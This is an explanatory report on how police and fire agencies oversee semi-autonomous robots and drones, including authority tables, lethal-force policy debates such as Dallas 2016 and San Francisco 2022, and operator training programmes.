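# Operator training and human oversight of semi-autonomous robots in public safety

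## What these robots do by themselves and who supervises them

Police, fire and rescue agencies use robots for work that would put a person in danger, such as inspecting a suspicious package, finding a barricaded gunman or searching a collapsed building. Bomb squads have relied on ground robots since the 1980s, and *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) dates their wider spread to the early 2000s. A person commands nearly every movement of the older machines. Many newer ones are semi-autonomous, meaning they perform some functions themselves, such as balancing, following a route or avoiding obstacles, while a person sets their task and can intervene.

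That last condition covers very different situations. The person who "can intervene" may be an officer holding a controller with the robot in view, or a guard twenty miles away who looks up when an alert sounds. How much either can do depends partly on which functions the robot performs by itself.

### Five machines and their tasks

The tracked bomb-disposal robot does the least by itself. When a squad sends a PackBot, a portable tracked robot, to inspect a suspicious package, the operator drives the tracks, raises the arm and works the gripper by remote control. In *Multi Mission Robotics for Public Safety*, a webinar from Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, a product manager who used to work on bomb-disposal robots explains that the operator also has to keep adjusting the robot's flippers (short extra tracks) to keep it balanced as it climbs stairs. Some functions are now automated.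 One tender on BidNet Direct, a site for government contracts, requires a bomb robot with at least four preset positions or functions. Obstacle avoidance came late, and a briefing written for the NDIA, a US defence industry association, after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing still listed it as something to develop for bomb-squad robots.

In October 2022 a kidnapping suspect in St. Petersburg, Florida, barricaded himself and a child inside a vehicle under a highway overpass. A drone had connectivity trouble there and police snipers could not see into the vehicle, so the SWAT team (the police unit for high-risk incidents) sent in Spot, a robot dog. Its live video let the team confirm that the man had no firearm and tell the rescuers where he and the child were, according to *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a guide from CJTTEC, a US centre that tests criminal-justice technology.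 The officers chose where the robot went and interpreted the video, while the robot placed its own feet. According to CJTTEC, a robot dog under manual control still balances, gets up after a fall and finds its way past some small obstacles, though it may need the operator's input to get around something as large as a car.

Drone as first responder (DFR) programmes send a drone to an emergency call, often from a rooftop dock and before officers arrive. Police in Chula Vista, California, started one in 2018, launching from the roof of their headquarters. According to *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, the drone streams video to an operations centre, where operators control it and pass information to officers in the field, who can also watch on their phones. These drones steady themselves in the air, and some police software can fly a drone along a preset route. People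 still choose which call to send the drone to and what the camera should look at.

A patrol robot moves around an assigned area, looking for anything out of place. In 2023 the New York police announced that a K5, a wheeled robot from Knightscope, would patrol Times Square and its subway station autonomously. Patrol robots drive the route themselves, and on some models software detects events that people have defined in advance, such as an open window or a person in a restricted area. People set the route and decide how to respond to alerts.

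The self-driving patrol vehicle extends this arrangement to the road. CJTTEC counts autonomous cars among the robotic products of recent years. If a department used one to circle a group of car parks at night, the car would steer, brake and stay in its lane, while a person would choose the area, watch the cameras and decide whether to send an officer. A steering error at road speed can do far more harm than one at walking pace, and the person has less time to catch it.

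### How widely agencies use them

The best-known adoption figure is for Spot. In November 2025 Kelly reported that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using it, and that about 2,000 Spots were in operation worldwide. Both numbers come from Boston Dynamics, which sells the robot, as do the counts for Houston (three) and Las Vegas (one). The company's customers are still mostly industrial. HuffPost Greece's *Ρομποτικοί σκύλοι στην υπηρεσία της ασφάλειας*, a report on a robot dog for the Athens municipal police, still repeated the figure of 60 in 2026.

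The word "standard" in Kelly's headline is an overstatement. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Joins Montgomery County PA Sheriff's Bomb Squad* puts the number of US bomb squads at 466. The 60-odd teams are not all US bomb squads, but even if they were, they would make up only about one in eight. Still, adoption does appear to have grown. CJTTEC's guide, which mentions no event later than December 2023, identified only a handful of US agencies that had bought a robot dog, although it counted agencies, while Boston Dynamics counted teams.

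Agencies kept buying robots in 2026. TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026) reported in November that Seattle already planned to get a second Spot and that the police department had not disclosed how often it had deployed the first. In August, TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs could soon be working with ICE* (2026) covered a federal notice of a possible purchase, worth $1 million to $2 million, for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

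Totals for the other machines are harder to find. Chula Vista had counted more than 16,000 drone responses by 2023, but one city's count is little guide to national use.

### Autonomy belongs to a function

Police tend to describe these robots as a whole rather than function by function. Daily Tidings' *Portland Police Adopts Spot* reports that an officer operates Portland's Spot by remote control and that the robot is "not operated by artificial intelligence", but adds that it has limited collision avoidance on board. Seattle police also said that Spot does not use AI to make independent decisions. Both statements may well be accurate about decisions, but they don't specify which movements the officer controls.

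Teleoperation is direct remote control, in which a person commands each movement. In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches progress and intervenes, while the robot carries out the movements. Isaacs and colleagues also describe assisted teleoperation, where the operator steers but the robot may, for example, avoid an obstacle in its path. In executive control, which they place furthest from direct control, the operator gives a high-level goal and the robot implements it, as on a patrol that nobody is watching.

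A single robot can fall into several of these categories, as Isaacs and colleagues point out. Bomb squads, for example, drive Spot by hand, while the company Asylon Robotics customises it for security patrols. Caltrans, California's transport department, assessed the patrol version as a possible guard for its sites. A robot can also combine categories within a single task. PNNL's *Assessing Equipment for First Responders* (2026) describes an August 2025 trial in which a US homeland security laboratory had emergency responders from six states try out three ground robots, chosen from a survey of 22 products. To find mock victims in an office building, the responders used both semi-autonomous functions and remote operation, according to EMS1's *Inside look*.

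For a Spot that an officer is driving, the accounts of CJTTEC, Boston Dynamics and TechSpot suggest roughly this division of work:

| Function | The robot's part | The operator's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking and climbing stairs | Keeps its balance and places its feet | Chooses the direction |
| Low obstacles | Steps over objects up to about 12 inches high | Usually nothing |
| Large obstacles, such as a car | May not find a way past | Steers around them |
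| Opening a door | Carries out most of the movement | Locates the handle and starts the action |
| Lifting a suspected bomb | Coordinates the joints of the arm | Guides the gripper by hand |
| Opening a zipped bag | Coordinates the joints of the arm | Guides every step, with practice |
| Judging whether a suspect is armed | Supplies video | Makes the judgement |

The division of work between robot and operator can also change. CJTTEC wrote that picking up an object requires input from the operator, but in its later webinar Boston Dynamics offers manual, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous ways of doing it. An operator can also switch off some functions during a deployment. An agency therefore needs to ask what starts and stops each function, and who is in a position to do either, rather than whether the robot as a whole is autonomous.

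### Three roles, and what each can stop

The operator, who for a drone is usually the remote pilot, controls or monitors the robot during a deployment and can act faster than anyone else. The operator can stop the robot, redirect it or take manual control of a function, but only while the communication link works. When the link drops, the robot follows settings that someone chose beforehand.

The authorising supervisor decides whether to send the robot out, can order it back, and approves any restricted use. The most serious restrictions are those on force. With Spot, officers at the scene can follow the live video on a larger screen, so the supervisor may see just what the operator sees. The supervisor has no controller, so an order to stop has to go through the operator. This works for decisions such as whether to enter a house, but it is too slow to help when the robot is already tipping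 over on the stairs.

The administrator manages accounts, permissions, operating limits, software updates, data retention and training records. Most of this officer's control over the robots comes before a deployment. An administrator can block an untrained officer's account or, where the product allows it, disable a function on every robot the agency owns. During a deployment, the administrator can't correct a bad turn in a corridor and may not know the robot is in use.

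The roles depend on each other. St. Petersburg's written policy allows only authorised SWAT personnel who have completed training to operate its tactical robots. To work, that rule needs reliable training records and somebody who will refuse to send the robot out when no qualified operator is on duty. Agencies divide the work differently. Boston Dynamics' *Oswego County Uses Spot to Help Keep First Responders and the Community* describes a fire at an aluminium plant in September 2025, when an official in Oswego County, New York, telephoned the coordinator of the county's drone and robotics programme around midnight to ask whether Spot was available. In a small team, one person may hold two or all three of the roles. When the officer who wants the robot also approves its use, the agency loses a check without having decided to remove it.

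The manufacturer can sometimes stop a robot too. Boston Dynamics' contracts prohibit customers from weaponising Spot, and CJTTEC notes that the company reserves the right to shut the robot down remotely if an agency does so. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Kelly that the public cannot rely on a company's goodwill for this. Her concern is reasonable, because it is up to the company to enforce the contract and it may have commercial reasons not to. The ban on weapons also doesn't address mistakes made in ordinary deployments.

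### What the person needs in order to oversee

A person in the right role also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Agencies and vendors often use the term for almost any live video feed, but video mainly provides information for the first of these. At the St. Petersburg overpass, the camera showed a man and a child in a vehicle. The man had no gun, which changed what kind of rescue made sense, but the officers still had to judge how he would react when people approached.

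Automation bias makes human supervision less reliable. It is the tendency to rely on automation without adequate checking, and so to accept wrong outputs or miss what the automation failed to report. For example, if a patrol robot's software flags a cleaner as an intruder, a guard may send an officer without looking at the video. If the software misses a real intruder, the guard may never look at the screen because there was no alert. The second error is harder to notice because nothing prompts the guard to check.

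Easier driving has a mixed effect on both problems. Boston Dynamics argues that automatic balance and obstacle avoidance reduce the operator's mental load, leaving more attention for the task and the surroundings. This is plausible, since someone busy adjusting flippers on a staircase isn't studying the landing above. But the company also presents not having to watch how the robot gets to its destination as an advantage, and an operator who isn't watching will probably be slower to notice when something goes wrong. CJTTEC reports that the Western Australian police bomb unit found that its robot dog's autonomy sometimes caused confusion and made it less precise than a tracked robot in high-risk situations. The unit still planned to use the robot dog, mainly for scouting and for opening a path for more reliable robots.

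Under a working definition, not a legal one, oversight is meaningful only when the person supervising the robot has the information, time, skill and authority to change what it does.

Before Spot arrived at the overpass, police could not rely on the drone to show them the inside of the vehicle because it had connectivity trouble. Piloting skill cannot make up for a missing picture. People can also block a robot's view on purpose, and CJTTEC warns of online advice to spray-paint a robot dog's cameras.

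Operators cannot intervene in time when events happen faster than people can react. The Western Australian robot fell over because of problems with its leg joints, and an operator with a tablet has little chance of stopping a fall that has already begun. Human oversight is useful earlier, when someone decides whether the robot should be on a staircase above people at all.

Smoke is the clearest example of why operator skill matters. Spot's cameras register smoke as a solid obstacle, so the operator needs to switch off obstacle avoidance in a smoky room. Boston Dynamics treats this as a matter of operator training. An operator who does not know about the setting may be unable to get the robot through the door, even with a working robot, a good communications link and permission to proceed. McNabb (2026) also reports that many robotic systems are relatively new and can be difficult to operate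 in demanding environments.

A supervisor can have everything needed to stop a robot except the authority to do so. For example, a guard at a remote monitoring centre might see a patrol robot following a teenager who has plainly just taken a wrong turn. The guard understands the situation, has several minutes to act and knows which button ends the patrol, but under the contract only the site manager may press it, and the site manager is not answering the phone.

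## Deciding which actions need a person's order

The guard cannot end the patrol because the contract gives the power to stop it to someone who might not be there. An agency can settle such questions before it buys a robot by listing the robot's functions and deciding, for each one, whether the robot may start it unprompted, who, if anyone, can order it, and who can stop it.

An agency can start by listing the robot's functions from its manual and control menus, including those officers never use, since they may still be active. Each attachment needs its own entry. The agency then puts every function into one of four classes. Functions in the first class run automatically whenever the robot needs them. Those in the second also start automatically, but a person must be able to stop them. Those in the third start only when a person orders them. Those in the fourth are prohibited, so nobody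 can order them during an incident, however good the reason seems, unless the written policy has been changed to allow them.

A heading like "navigation" is too broad to classify, since choosing a destination is a different decision from stepping around a chair. For a robot dog, a first draft might look like this:

| Function | Class |
| --- | --- |
| Keeping its balance | Automatic |
| Getting up after a fall | Automatic, with a person able to stop it |
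| Steering around obstacles | Automatic, with a person able to stop it |
| Following a route that a person has set | Automatic, with a person able to stop it |
| Choosing a destination or patrol area | Only on a person's order |
| Entering a home | Only on a person's order |
| Playing a recorded announcement | Only on a person's order |
| Carrying a two-way conversation | Only on a person's order, with a person speaking |
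| Answering people with computer-generated replies | Prohibited |
| Detecting that someone is present | Automatic, with a person able to stop it |
| Matching a face to a name | Only on a person's order |
| Touching or blocking a person | Prohibited, except in a rescue or to keep someone away from a hazard |
| Using or threatening force | Prohibited |

Some of these choices are debatable. Getting up can be more dangerous than balancing, because a robot that has fallen against an injured person could hurt them with its legs as it gets up. The operator should therefore be able to keep it still.

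### Movement, and what counts as control

Several entries in the table follow *Police Robots*, a framework from the Policing Project, a policing-reform group at New York University's law school. The group offers it as a template for regulation and as guidance for agencies and vendors, so it has no legal force. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, describes Isaacs's team as the one behind the project's advice, so the framework and the paper by Isaacs and colleagues are not independent sources.

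Under the Policing Project's *Accountability* rules, human operators decide where a police robot goes or patrols and how it interacts with its environment and with people. The robot may make some navigation decisions itself, such as how to avoid an obstacle or hazard. Software may help choose a patrol area if a person takes part in the decision.

The comment beneath the rule is looser, requiring operators to exercise only "a reasonable degree of control" over these decisions. According to a footnote, courts have probably not yet had a chance to define that level of control. The Policing Project suggests looking to research on how people interact with robots. That research may eventually help courts, but operators already need to know when to intervene.

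Suppose an officer taps a point on a map and the robot dog plans its own path there, through the yard behind someone's house to get around a parked van. If the detour counts as obstacle avoidance, the robot could take it without a person's order, yet an officer on foot might have needed a warrant to cross that yard.

Time raises a similar difficulty. CJTTEC gives the top speed of robot dogs as about 3 metres per second, so an operator who looks away for ten seconds may find the robot 30 metres further on. That is probably reasonable control in an empty warehouse, but probably not in an occupied block of flats. A patrol route can also go out of date. A supervisor who approved it on Monday did decide where the robot would go, but a protest may have gathered along it by Friday.

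Obstacle avoidance can also become an interaction with a person. For example, a robot that stops in a narrow corridor to avoid hitting someone may block that person's only way out.

An agency can replace the phrase with limits that an operator can follow. For example, it could require a new order at every property boundary, end approval of a patrol route when the shift ends, and require the operator to watch continuously whenever people are nearby. The right limits will differ between a car park and a school, but in both places the operator would know when the robot has gone beyond its order.

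### Homes, conversations and faces

Under the Policing Project's *Search* proposals, police would need a warrant to send a robot onto private property wherever an officer would need one to enter, with the same exceptions for emergencies. To use a robot in carrying out a search warrant, they would also need a specific reason, such as a suspected trap. They would have to record that reason before the robot goes in, in a form nobody can alter. A statement on a body-worn camera would be enough.

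Robots should not be given every power that police officers have, as Isaacs and colleagues argue. A rule that restrains officers usually makes sense for robots too, because an unjustified search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot conducts it. But many police powers exist because officers are in danger, and a robot's operator usually isn't. After an arrest in a home, for instance, officers are allowed to sweep the other rooms, partly for their own protection. Isaacs and colleagues suggest allowing a robot to do this only when police have reason to believe that other people are there. By the same reasoning, shots fired at a robot do not justify force in the way that shots fired at an officer might.

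The Policing Project wants a human operator to conduct any two-way conversation through a robot, and to begin by giving their name and agency. General announcements in an emergency are exempt. Read literally, the rule requires the person driving the robot to speak, although a trained negotiator would be a better choice in a standoff. The stated purpose is for people to know that they are dealing with a human being and who it is. Either the driver or a negotiator would serve that purpose, but a chatbot would not, even if an officer checked its replies.

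Deciding whether identification needs a person's order is harder, because the same camera can be used to detect people and to identify them. The Policing Project leaves it to regulation to specify which kinds of analysis a robot may perform. When Isaacs and colleagues surveyed state drone laws in 2023, only Illinois and Minnesota had addressed facial recognition on police drones, so most agencies had to make their own rule. Because a wrong match could send armed officers towards the wrong person, it makes sense to require a supervisor's order for each match and to have an officer compare the images before anybody acts on the result.

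Under the Policing Project's *Force* proposals, a robot should not intentionally touch people without their consent, push an object against them or obstruct their movement. The exceptions are protecting the person's safety during a search and rescue operation and keeping people away from a hazard. Closing a door to trap a suspect would presumably break this rule even if the robot never came near him.

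### Dallas, July 2016

On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers after a protest in Dallas, then held out in a community college. Police negotiated with him for several hours. Police chief David Brown told reporters the next morning that the talks had broken down into an exchange of gunfire, according to the Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* (2016).

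Brown asked his team for an idea. They attached about a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, sent it to within a few feet of Johnson and detonated the charge, killing him, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). It was the first time US police had killed someone with a robot. Brown said the team had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes. He had asked how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down. "That was the extent of my guidance," he said, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016).

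Dallas police controlled the robot remotely and chose the target and the moment themselves. Oversight also depends on how a department authorises an action, and here it authorised a killing by a method that its officers had just invented. Brown had the authority of a chief, but he gave very little guidance, and the team had almost no time to examine the plan. He later said that two students had been hiding in the building during the standoff. A supervisor needs to ask who else is inside before approving an explosion, and a policy written beforehand can require this.

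Brown defended the decision and said he would do it again to save officers' lives. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to bring charges against the officers. That ended the criminal case, but it doesn't show that police made the decision in a sound way. The authorities had withheld the negotiation transcripts and other evidence, KERA News reported at the time, so outsiders could not easily judge whether police had run out of alternatives.

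### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

San Francisco tried to decide in advance whether police robots could use lethal force. A state law, Assembly Bill 481, requires California police to get their local governing body's approval for military-style equipment, including remotely piloted ground vehicles. The city's police department had 17 robots, 12 of them working. Its first draft policy did not address whether they could use lethal force, according to Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing it. Peskin added a ban on using robots for force against any person. The following week, the police replaced his sentence with one allowing deadly force as an option when lives were at imminent risk, as Mission Local (2022) reported. Peskin accepted the change, and the committee recommended the policy on November 14, 2022.

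The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) records that on November 29 the board, the city's legislature, then tightened the clause and passed the ordinance on its first reading by 8 votes to 3. Before using deadly force by robot, officers would have had to try other kinds of force and de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work. Only the chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could have authorised it.

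The three supervisors who had voted against the policy joined protesters outside City Hall on December 5. The next day the board voted 8–3 to replace the clause with the sentence "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option", then passed the amended ordinance 11–0, again on a first reading. It sent the question of lethal force back to committee, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022). The board gave the ordinance final approval on December 13, voting 10–1, and the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Use of Equipment Policy* (2023) took effect on January 22, 2023.

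The permission to use robots to kill never took effect because it had passed only one of the two required votes. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, as posted in May 2026, still included the ban.

The ban covers only deadly force, whereas the one Peskin first proposed covered force of any kind. It is not always clear beforehand whether force will be deadly. The San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) describes a robot delivering an explosive charge to breach a building and disorient a dangerous person inside. It classes such a charge as intermediate force, or as the next level up if it causes serious injury or death. But a supervisor has to approve the charge before anyone knows what it will do, so the supervisor should treat it as deadly when deciding.

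Attachments can also make a robot lethal, which an agency would miss if its table listed only "bomb-disposal robot." San Francisco's robots can carry a disruptor, a tube that uses a shotgun shell to fire water at a suspected bomb. Mission Local reported that police in Oakland acknowledged they could load theirs with live rounds in an emergency, before they dropped a proposal to allow lethal force by robot.

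### The argument over a last resort

San Francisco's police chief, William Scott, called the use of robots in potentially deadly situations a last resort and said the department needed the option in case of mass violence. The department said it had no plans to fit its robots with firearms. Peskin had accepted the police wording because the department persuaded him that lethal force might sometimes be the only option.

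Isaacs and colleagues also report an argument for remote force in general, which is that officers who fear for their lives judge badly, and distance would let them hold fire and give negotiators more time. A robot could also carry a Taser within range of an armed person whom an officer could not safely approach. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on armed police robots, he similarly argued that police sometimes need them for less-lethal force, according to Governing.

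Opponents doubt that distance would make officers more restrained. Isaacs and colleagues warn that an operator may find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen than a person in the same room. They also say that when several people watch and share the decision, each may feel less responsible, although a group might also be calmer. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that a robot's operator has a poorer sense of the scene than an officer there would, which makes force against the wrong person more likely. In a separate paper, the ACLU expects real rescue scenarios to be rare and sees great potential for overuse, even with a person at the controls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says that police have other options even in extreme circumstances and that they tend to extend equipment to new uses. KQED reported that during San Francisco's debate, Supervisor Dean Preston objected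 that police already used unjustified deadly force disproportionately against Black and Brown people.

There is very little evidence to settle this. According to the Policing Project, US police have not used lethal force by robot since Dallas, and one case is not enough to tell whether police with a standing permission would use it only as a last resort. The group proposes a moratorium on lethal and less-lethal force by robot, and on using robots to threaten people physically, while researchers study the effects. A moratorium seems the better default for an agency writing its table now, because the permission would be in force every day, while the people asking for it describe emergencies they expect almost never to face.

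Reserving the decision for senior officers does not answer the objections either. In Dallas the chief himself approved the plan, so San Francisco's short list of authorised officials would not have prevented it. Requiring a senior officer's approval may make approvals rarer, but it can also mean that the person deciding is further from the scene and knows less about it.

### Contracts and state laws

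A manufacturer's contract may prohibit what an agency's policy allows. Boston Dynamics' ban on arming Spot extends to Tasers and pepper spray, according to CJTTEC, and its terms of sale forbid intentionally using the robot "to harm or intimidate any person or animal". A team that sends Spot at a suspect during a standoff to frighten him out might therefore breach the terms even if the robot is unarmed.

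The company reserves the right to shut down an armed robot remotely, and according to the ACLU of Florida, it also says it will revoke the licence of any customer that arms one. Neither measure is dependable during an incident, because the company would first have to learn what was happening, and a remote shutdown presumably needs a connection to the robot. The terms also bind only the company's own customers. Remotec, another manufacturer, made the robot that Dallas used, and Ghost Robotics has built a robot dog with a rifle for the military market. The Policing Project would require every vendor to be able to disable robots, or particular features, when an agency breaks the law or the terms of service. Disabling one feature seems safer than stopping the whole robot, which might leave it blocking a doorway that officers need.

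In 2023, Isaacs and colleagues found few state laws on armed robots. Seven states had addressed weapons on police drones, which federal aviation rules already prohibited, but there was little regulation of ground robots. A Rhode Island bill that would have banned most police robots failed. The magazine Governing later described a New York bill that would prohibit armed police robots and unarmed ones that "may potentially cause injury". Before relying on any of this, an agency should have a lawyer check what its legislature passed in 2025 and 2026.

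An agency's policy should cover any function that the law does not address. John Lindsay-Poland of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that monitors California's equipment law, told Fortune (2022) that many of the approved policies were vague about armed robots and that some departments might presume they had permission. The table therefore needs a "prohibited" class, because leaving a function off the list does not prohibit it.

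### A barricaded suspect, decision by decision

Suppose a man has fired a shot inside his house and refuses to come out. His sister, who is standing outside, believes he is alone. The police have a robot dog with an arm, a camera and a loudspeaker, and the agency has adopted the classes above. Its authority table for the night might read:

| Decision | Who decides | On what information | If that person cannot be reached |
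| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy the robot | Authorising supervisor | The emergency call and the list of qualified operators | The next officer on a written list decides; otherwise the robot stays in the van |
| Enter the house | Authorising supervisor | The warrant or the facts of the emergency, who may be inside and the reason for using a robot | The next officer on the list decides; otherwise the robot waits outside |
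| Choose which room to search | Operator | Live video and a floor plan | A second qualified operator takes over; otherwise the robot stops |
| Step around furniture | The robot, unless the operator stops it | Its cameras and sensors | If the link drops, the robot stops |
| Talk to the man | Negotiator, who gives a name and agency | Live sound and what the sister has said | Another negotiator speaks; otherwise there is no conversation |
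| Match his face to a name | Authorising supervisor, with an officer checking the result | A clear image and a reason for needing the match | The next officer on the list decides; otherwise there is no match |
| Touch or move someone during a rescue | Authorising supervisor | Video of the person and medical advice | The next officer on the list decides; otherwise the robot keeps its distance |
| Use the robot for force | Nobody | None is sufficient | The prohibition stands |
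| Stop or withdraw the robot | Operator, or the supervisor through the operator | Any sign of danger or malfunction | The operator acts without approval |

The last column prevents a missed call from counting as permission. If nobody on the list answers, the robot does not take the riskier step. The robot never needs approval to stop, and the guard's contract was wrong on this point.

San Francisco's rule on flashbangs, grenades that stun people with light and noise, is a useful model for the written list. According to the San Francisco Police Department, at least one of several officers, ranging from a team leader or tactical lieutenant to the chief, must approve their use. The team can therefore get approval even if one officer can't be reached, and an officer close to the scene can make the decision. This arrangement suits sending a robot into a house, where a delay may lead to deaths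 and the robot is unlikely to hurt anyone by going in.

Now suppose the robot reaches the hallway and its camera shows a woman lying on the kitchen floor. The sister was wrong, and the supervisor had approved the entry believing the man was alone. The operator stops the robot and reports what the video shows. The supervisor is on another radio channel and does not answer, so the operator calls the tactical lieutenant, who is next on the list.

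During a standoff, a lieutenant may have to decide whether a robot can drag an injured woman out by her jacket. The Policing Project's exception covers contact necessary for a person's safety during a search and rescue operation, but it isn't obvious that a standoff counts as one. If the agency has decided beforehand that it does, the lieutenant can focus on whether moving her would make her injuries worse.

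Then the man fires at the robot. He has damaged police property, and the operator may back the robot away without asking anyone. If he turns the gun on officers outside, they follow their ordinary rules on force, and the robot only supplies video. If a senior commander radios the operator an order to ram him, the table gives the operator written grounds to refuse.

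## Selecting and training operators

Written grounds for refusing an order only help if the operator is willing to cite them to a senior commander over the radio. Policy can make this easier. Denver police forbid anyone, whatever their rank, to order a drone flight that the operator considers unsafe, according to *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS* (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025), a NASA report on staffing small drones. The operator also has to know the machine well enough to recognise a bad order. Training can provide that knowledge, but willingness to speak up probably depends more on whom the agency selects.

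### Choosing operators

Denver picks its drone operators from officers who volunteer, and wanted about 10 to 15 operators. Candidates do not need flying experience, but they must be in good standing, show a strong interest in drones and have a record of using department property responsibly. These criteria are sensible, but they do not measure how well an officer can watch a screen for half an hour.

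Success in a previous job may not predict how well someone will operate a robot. Chris Sadler, director of a public-safety innovation centre in Virginia, told Scheff and colleagues that some people in York County's fire department who struggled with traditional firefighting had discovered a passion for operating drones. This anecdote is evidence of enthusiasm rather than skill, but it is a reason to open applications to the whole department. In New York, the police and fire departments also require a psychological assessment for candidates who have passed the federal drone exam, according to Charles Werner, founder of the public-safety drone group DRONERESPONDERS.

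The US Army's 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, a helicopter unit, selects its officers far more thoroughly. Volunteers whose applications pass review usually face a week of assessment, then an interview board. Evaluators may change the events along the way to see how a candidate learns, and they give no feedback during the week. Police departments are unlikely to do all this to choose robot dog operators, but they could change the task partway through an assessment.

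An instructor could ask each volunteer to drive the robot through an empty building, find a marked box and report progress by radio, then cut the video without warning. The agency wants a candidate who stops the robot and reports the lost video over one who keeps driving from memory because they assume the box is close, even if the second candidate drives better. The agency would have to compare trial results with later performance to find out whether the exercise predicts it.

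### What four agencies teach

Three members of the SWAT team in St. Petersburg, Florida, learned to use Spot in a one-week course run by FlyMotion, the reseller that sold the city the robot and its add-ons for $226,000. According to CJTTEC, the trainees practised switching the robot on and off, manoeuvring it with the controller, taking it up and down stairs and over different types of ground, picking up and dragging objects, and opening doors. The department introduced Spot to the public in February 2022, and by October the team was able to use it at the highway overpass.

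That list covers only what the robot does when it is working properly. It doesn't include a lost link (a broken connection between operator and robot), a blocked camera, or an exercise in which the operator has to decide that the robot is wrong. FlyMotion may have covered some of this, since CJTTEC sums up the whole week in one sentence. The department also depends on only three operators, so if one goes on leave and another is promoted, one person is left to run the $226,000 robot. CJTTEC advises agencies to find out before buying whether they will need to pay for more training when officers leave.

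The Los Angeles Fire Department trains its drone pilots in three levels. Any member can begin by attending a session run by the department's pilots. To reach Level 1, a trainee needs the federal certificate and ten recorded flight hours, four of them supervised by a lead pilot. The trainee then takes a one-day examination, which consists of a written paper, a timed manoeuvring test and three practical scenarios. In the scenarios, the trainee gives an incident commander a view of a burning building, produces an aerial map, and collects images for an investigation, such as an arson case, without breaking the chain of custody.

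Level 2 adds flying indoors and at night, and Level 3 adds hazardous materials and equipment such as thermal cameras. A Level 1 pilot can therefore fly at a daytime festival but not inside a dark warehouse. The levels are useful because they let the department approve pilots for work they have shown they can do before they can do everything.

The competencies listed in the Los Angeles requirements also omit lost link and automation that gives a wrong result. They do include decision-making and risk management, and an examiner could easily build a fault into a scenario. Denver trains every week and covers search law and privacy as well as flying. Its policy requires procedures for lost link, but Scheff and colleagues do not list practising them among the training topics. The programme was only just starting when they described it, with its full launch planned for January 2025, so the training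 may have changed since.

York County's drone operators train for eight hours twice a month, once by day and once by night, often with the SWAT team, for a total of 192 hours a year. Sadler's reason is that, although flying a drone is fairly easy, knowing the rules, choosing where to put the drone and tracking a moving person take practice that textbooks can't provide.

| Programme | Time | Main content | Assessment | Apparent gap |
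| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| St. Petersburg robot dog | One week | Driving, stairs, doors, handling objects | CJTTEC describes none | Faults, lost link, judgement |
| Los Angeles drones, Level 1 | Ten flight hours, plus study | Flying, airspace, video, data handling | Written paper, flying test and three scenarios | Faults and lost link |
| Denver drones | Weekly sessions, no stated total | Flying, policy, search law, privacy | Federal exam | A flying test, practice with faults |
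| York County drones | 16 hours a month | Day and night exercises, work with SWAT | Federal exam | Practice with faults |

The times are hard to compare because Los Angeles counts hours in the air and York County counts whole sessions. The last column matters more. A 2012 US military standard, which Scheff and colleagues also describe, calls for drone crews to show that they can control the aircraft through an emergency or system malfunction during a mission. None of the four public-safety programmes clearly requires this.

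### The federal certificate and the published standards

The three drone programmes all require a certificate under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small drones. Candidates sit a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as airspace, weather, regulations and emergency procedures. Anyone who fails has to wait 14 days before trying again. The exam involves no flying, so a person who has never flown a drone can pass it.

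The exam also leaves out most skills specific to police and fire work, such as following a suspect without losing him behind a building or preserving video as evidence. It doesn't cover the software that a particular agency has bought, either. A candidate may correctly answer a question about lost link without ever having watched a drone fly home by itself. FAA rules do not apply to robot dogs or, as Denver's policy notes, to flights entirely indoors, where a police drone may come closest to people.

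Scheff and colleagues wrote that there was no officially approved training programme beyond Part 107. Two voluntary standards partly fill this gap. NFPA 2400, first published by the US National Fire Protection Association in 2019, covers public-safety drone programmes, including staff qualifications. ASTM F3379, first published by ASTM International in 2020, is a guide to training public-safety drone pilots. Both organisations revise their standards, so an agency should check which edition is current and cite it by year in its policy, so that later readers know which edition was meant. DRONERESPONDERS was also working on a common standard and training programme for remote pilots, which it hoped to launch in 2025.

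These documents cover drones. A team that operates robot dogs can copy their general approach but will have to write its own material on stairs, doors and falls.

### Why driving skill does not teach supervision

Operators who drive a robot manually find out about their mistakes almost at once. If they push the stick too far and the robot hits a door frame, they push it less next time. Supervising a robot gives them much less feedback like this. The robot may climb forty staircases without trouble while the operator does nothing, and the operator mostly learns that there is no need to intervene.

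Operators still need to practice driving. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial plants, pointed out that when a person has to take manual control, something has probably already gone wrong, so the situation will call for unusual actions. The person therefore needs more skill than average and a lighter workload. Automation gives operators less practice at driving, yet they have to take over when driving is hardest. A course has to teach trainees manual control and how to recognize when they will need it.

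Operators must first know what the robot senses. A new operator won't guess from the video that Spot treats smoke as solid, for instance, because on the screen it looks like ordinary smoke. The instructor can stop at the entrance to a corridor and ask the trainee what the robot will treat as solid, then send it in to check. Glass doors, mirrors and hanging plastic are worth trying.

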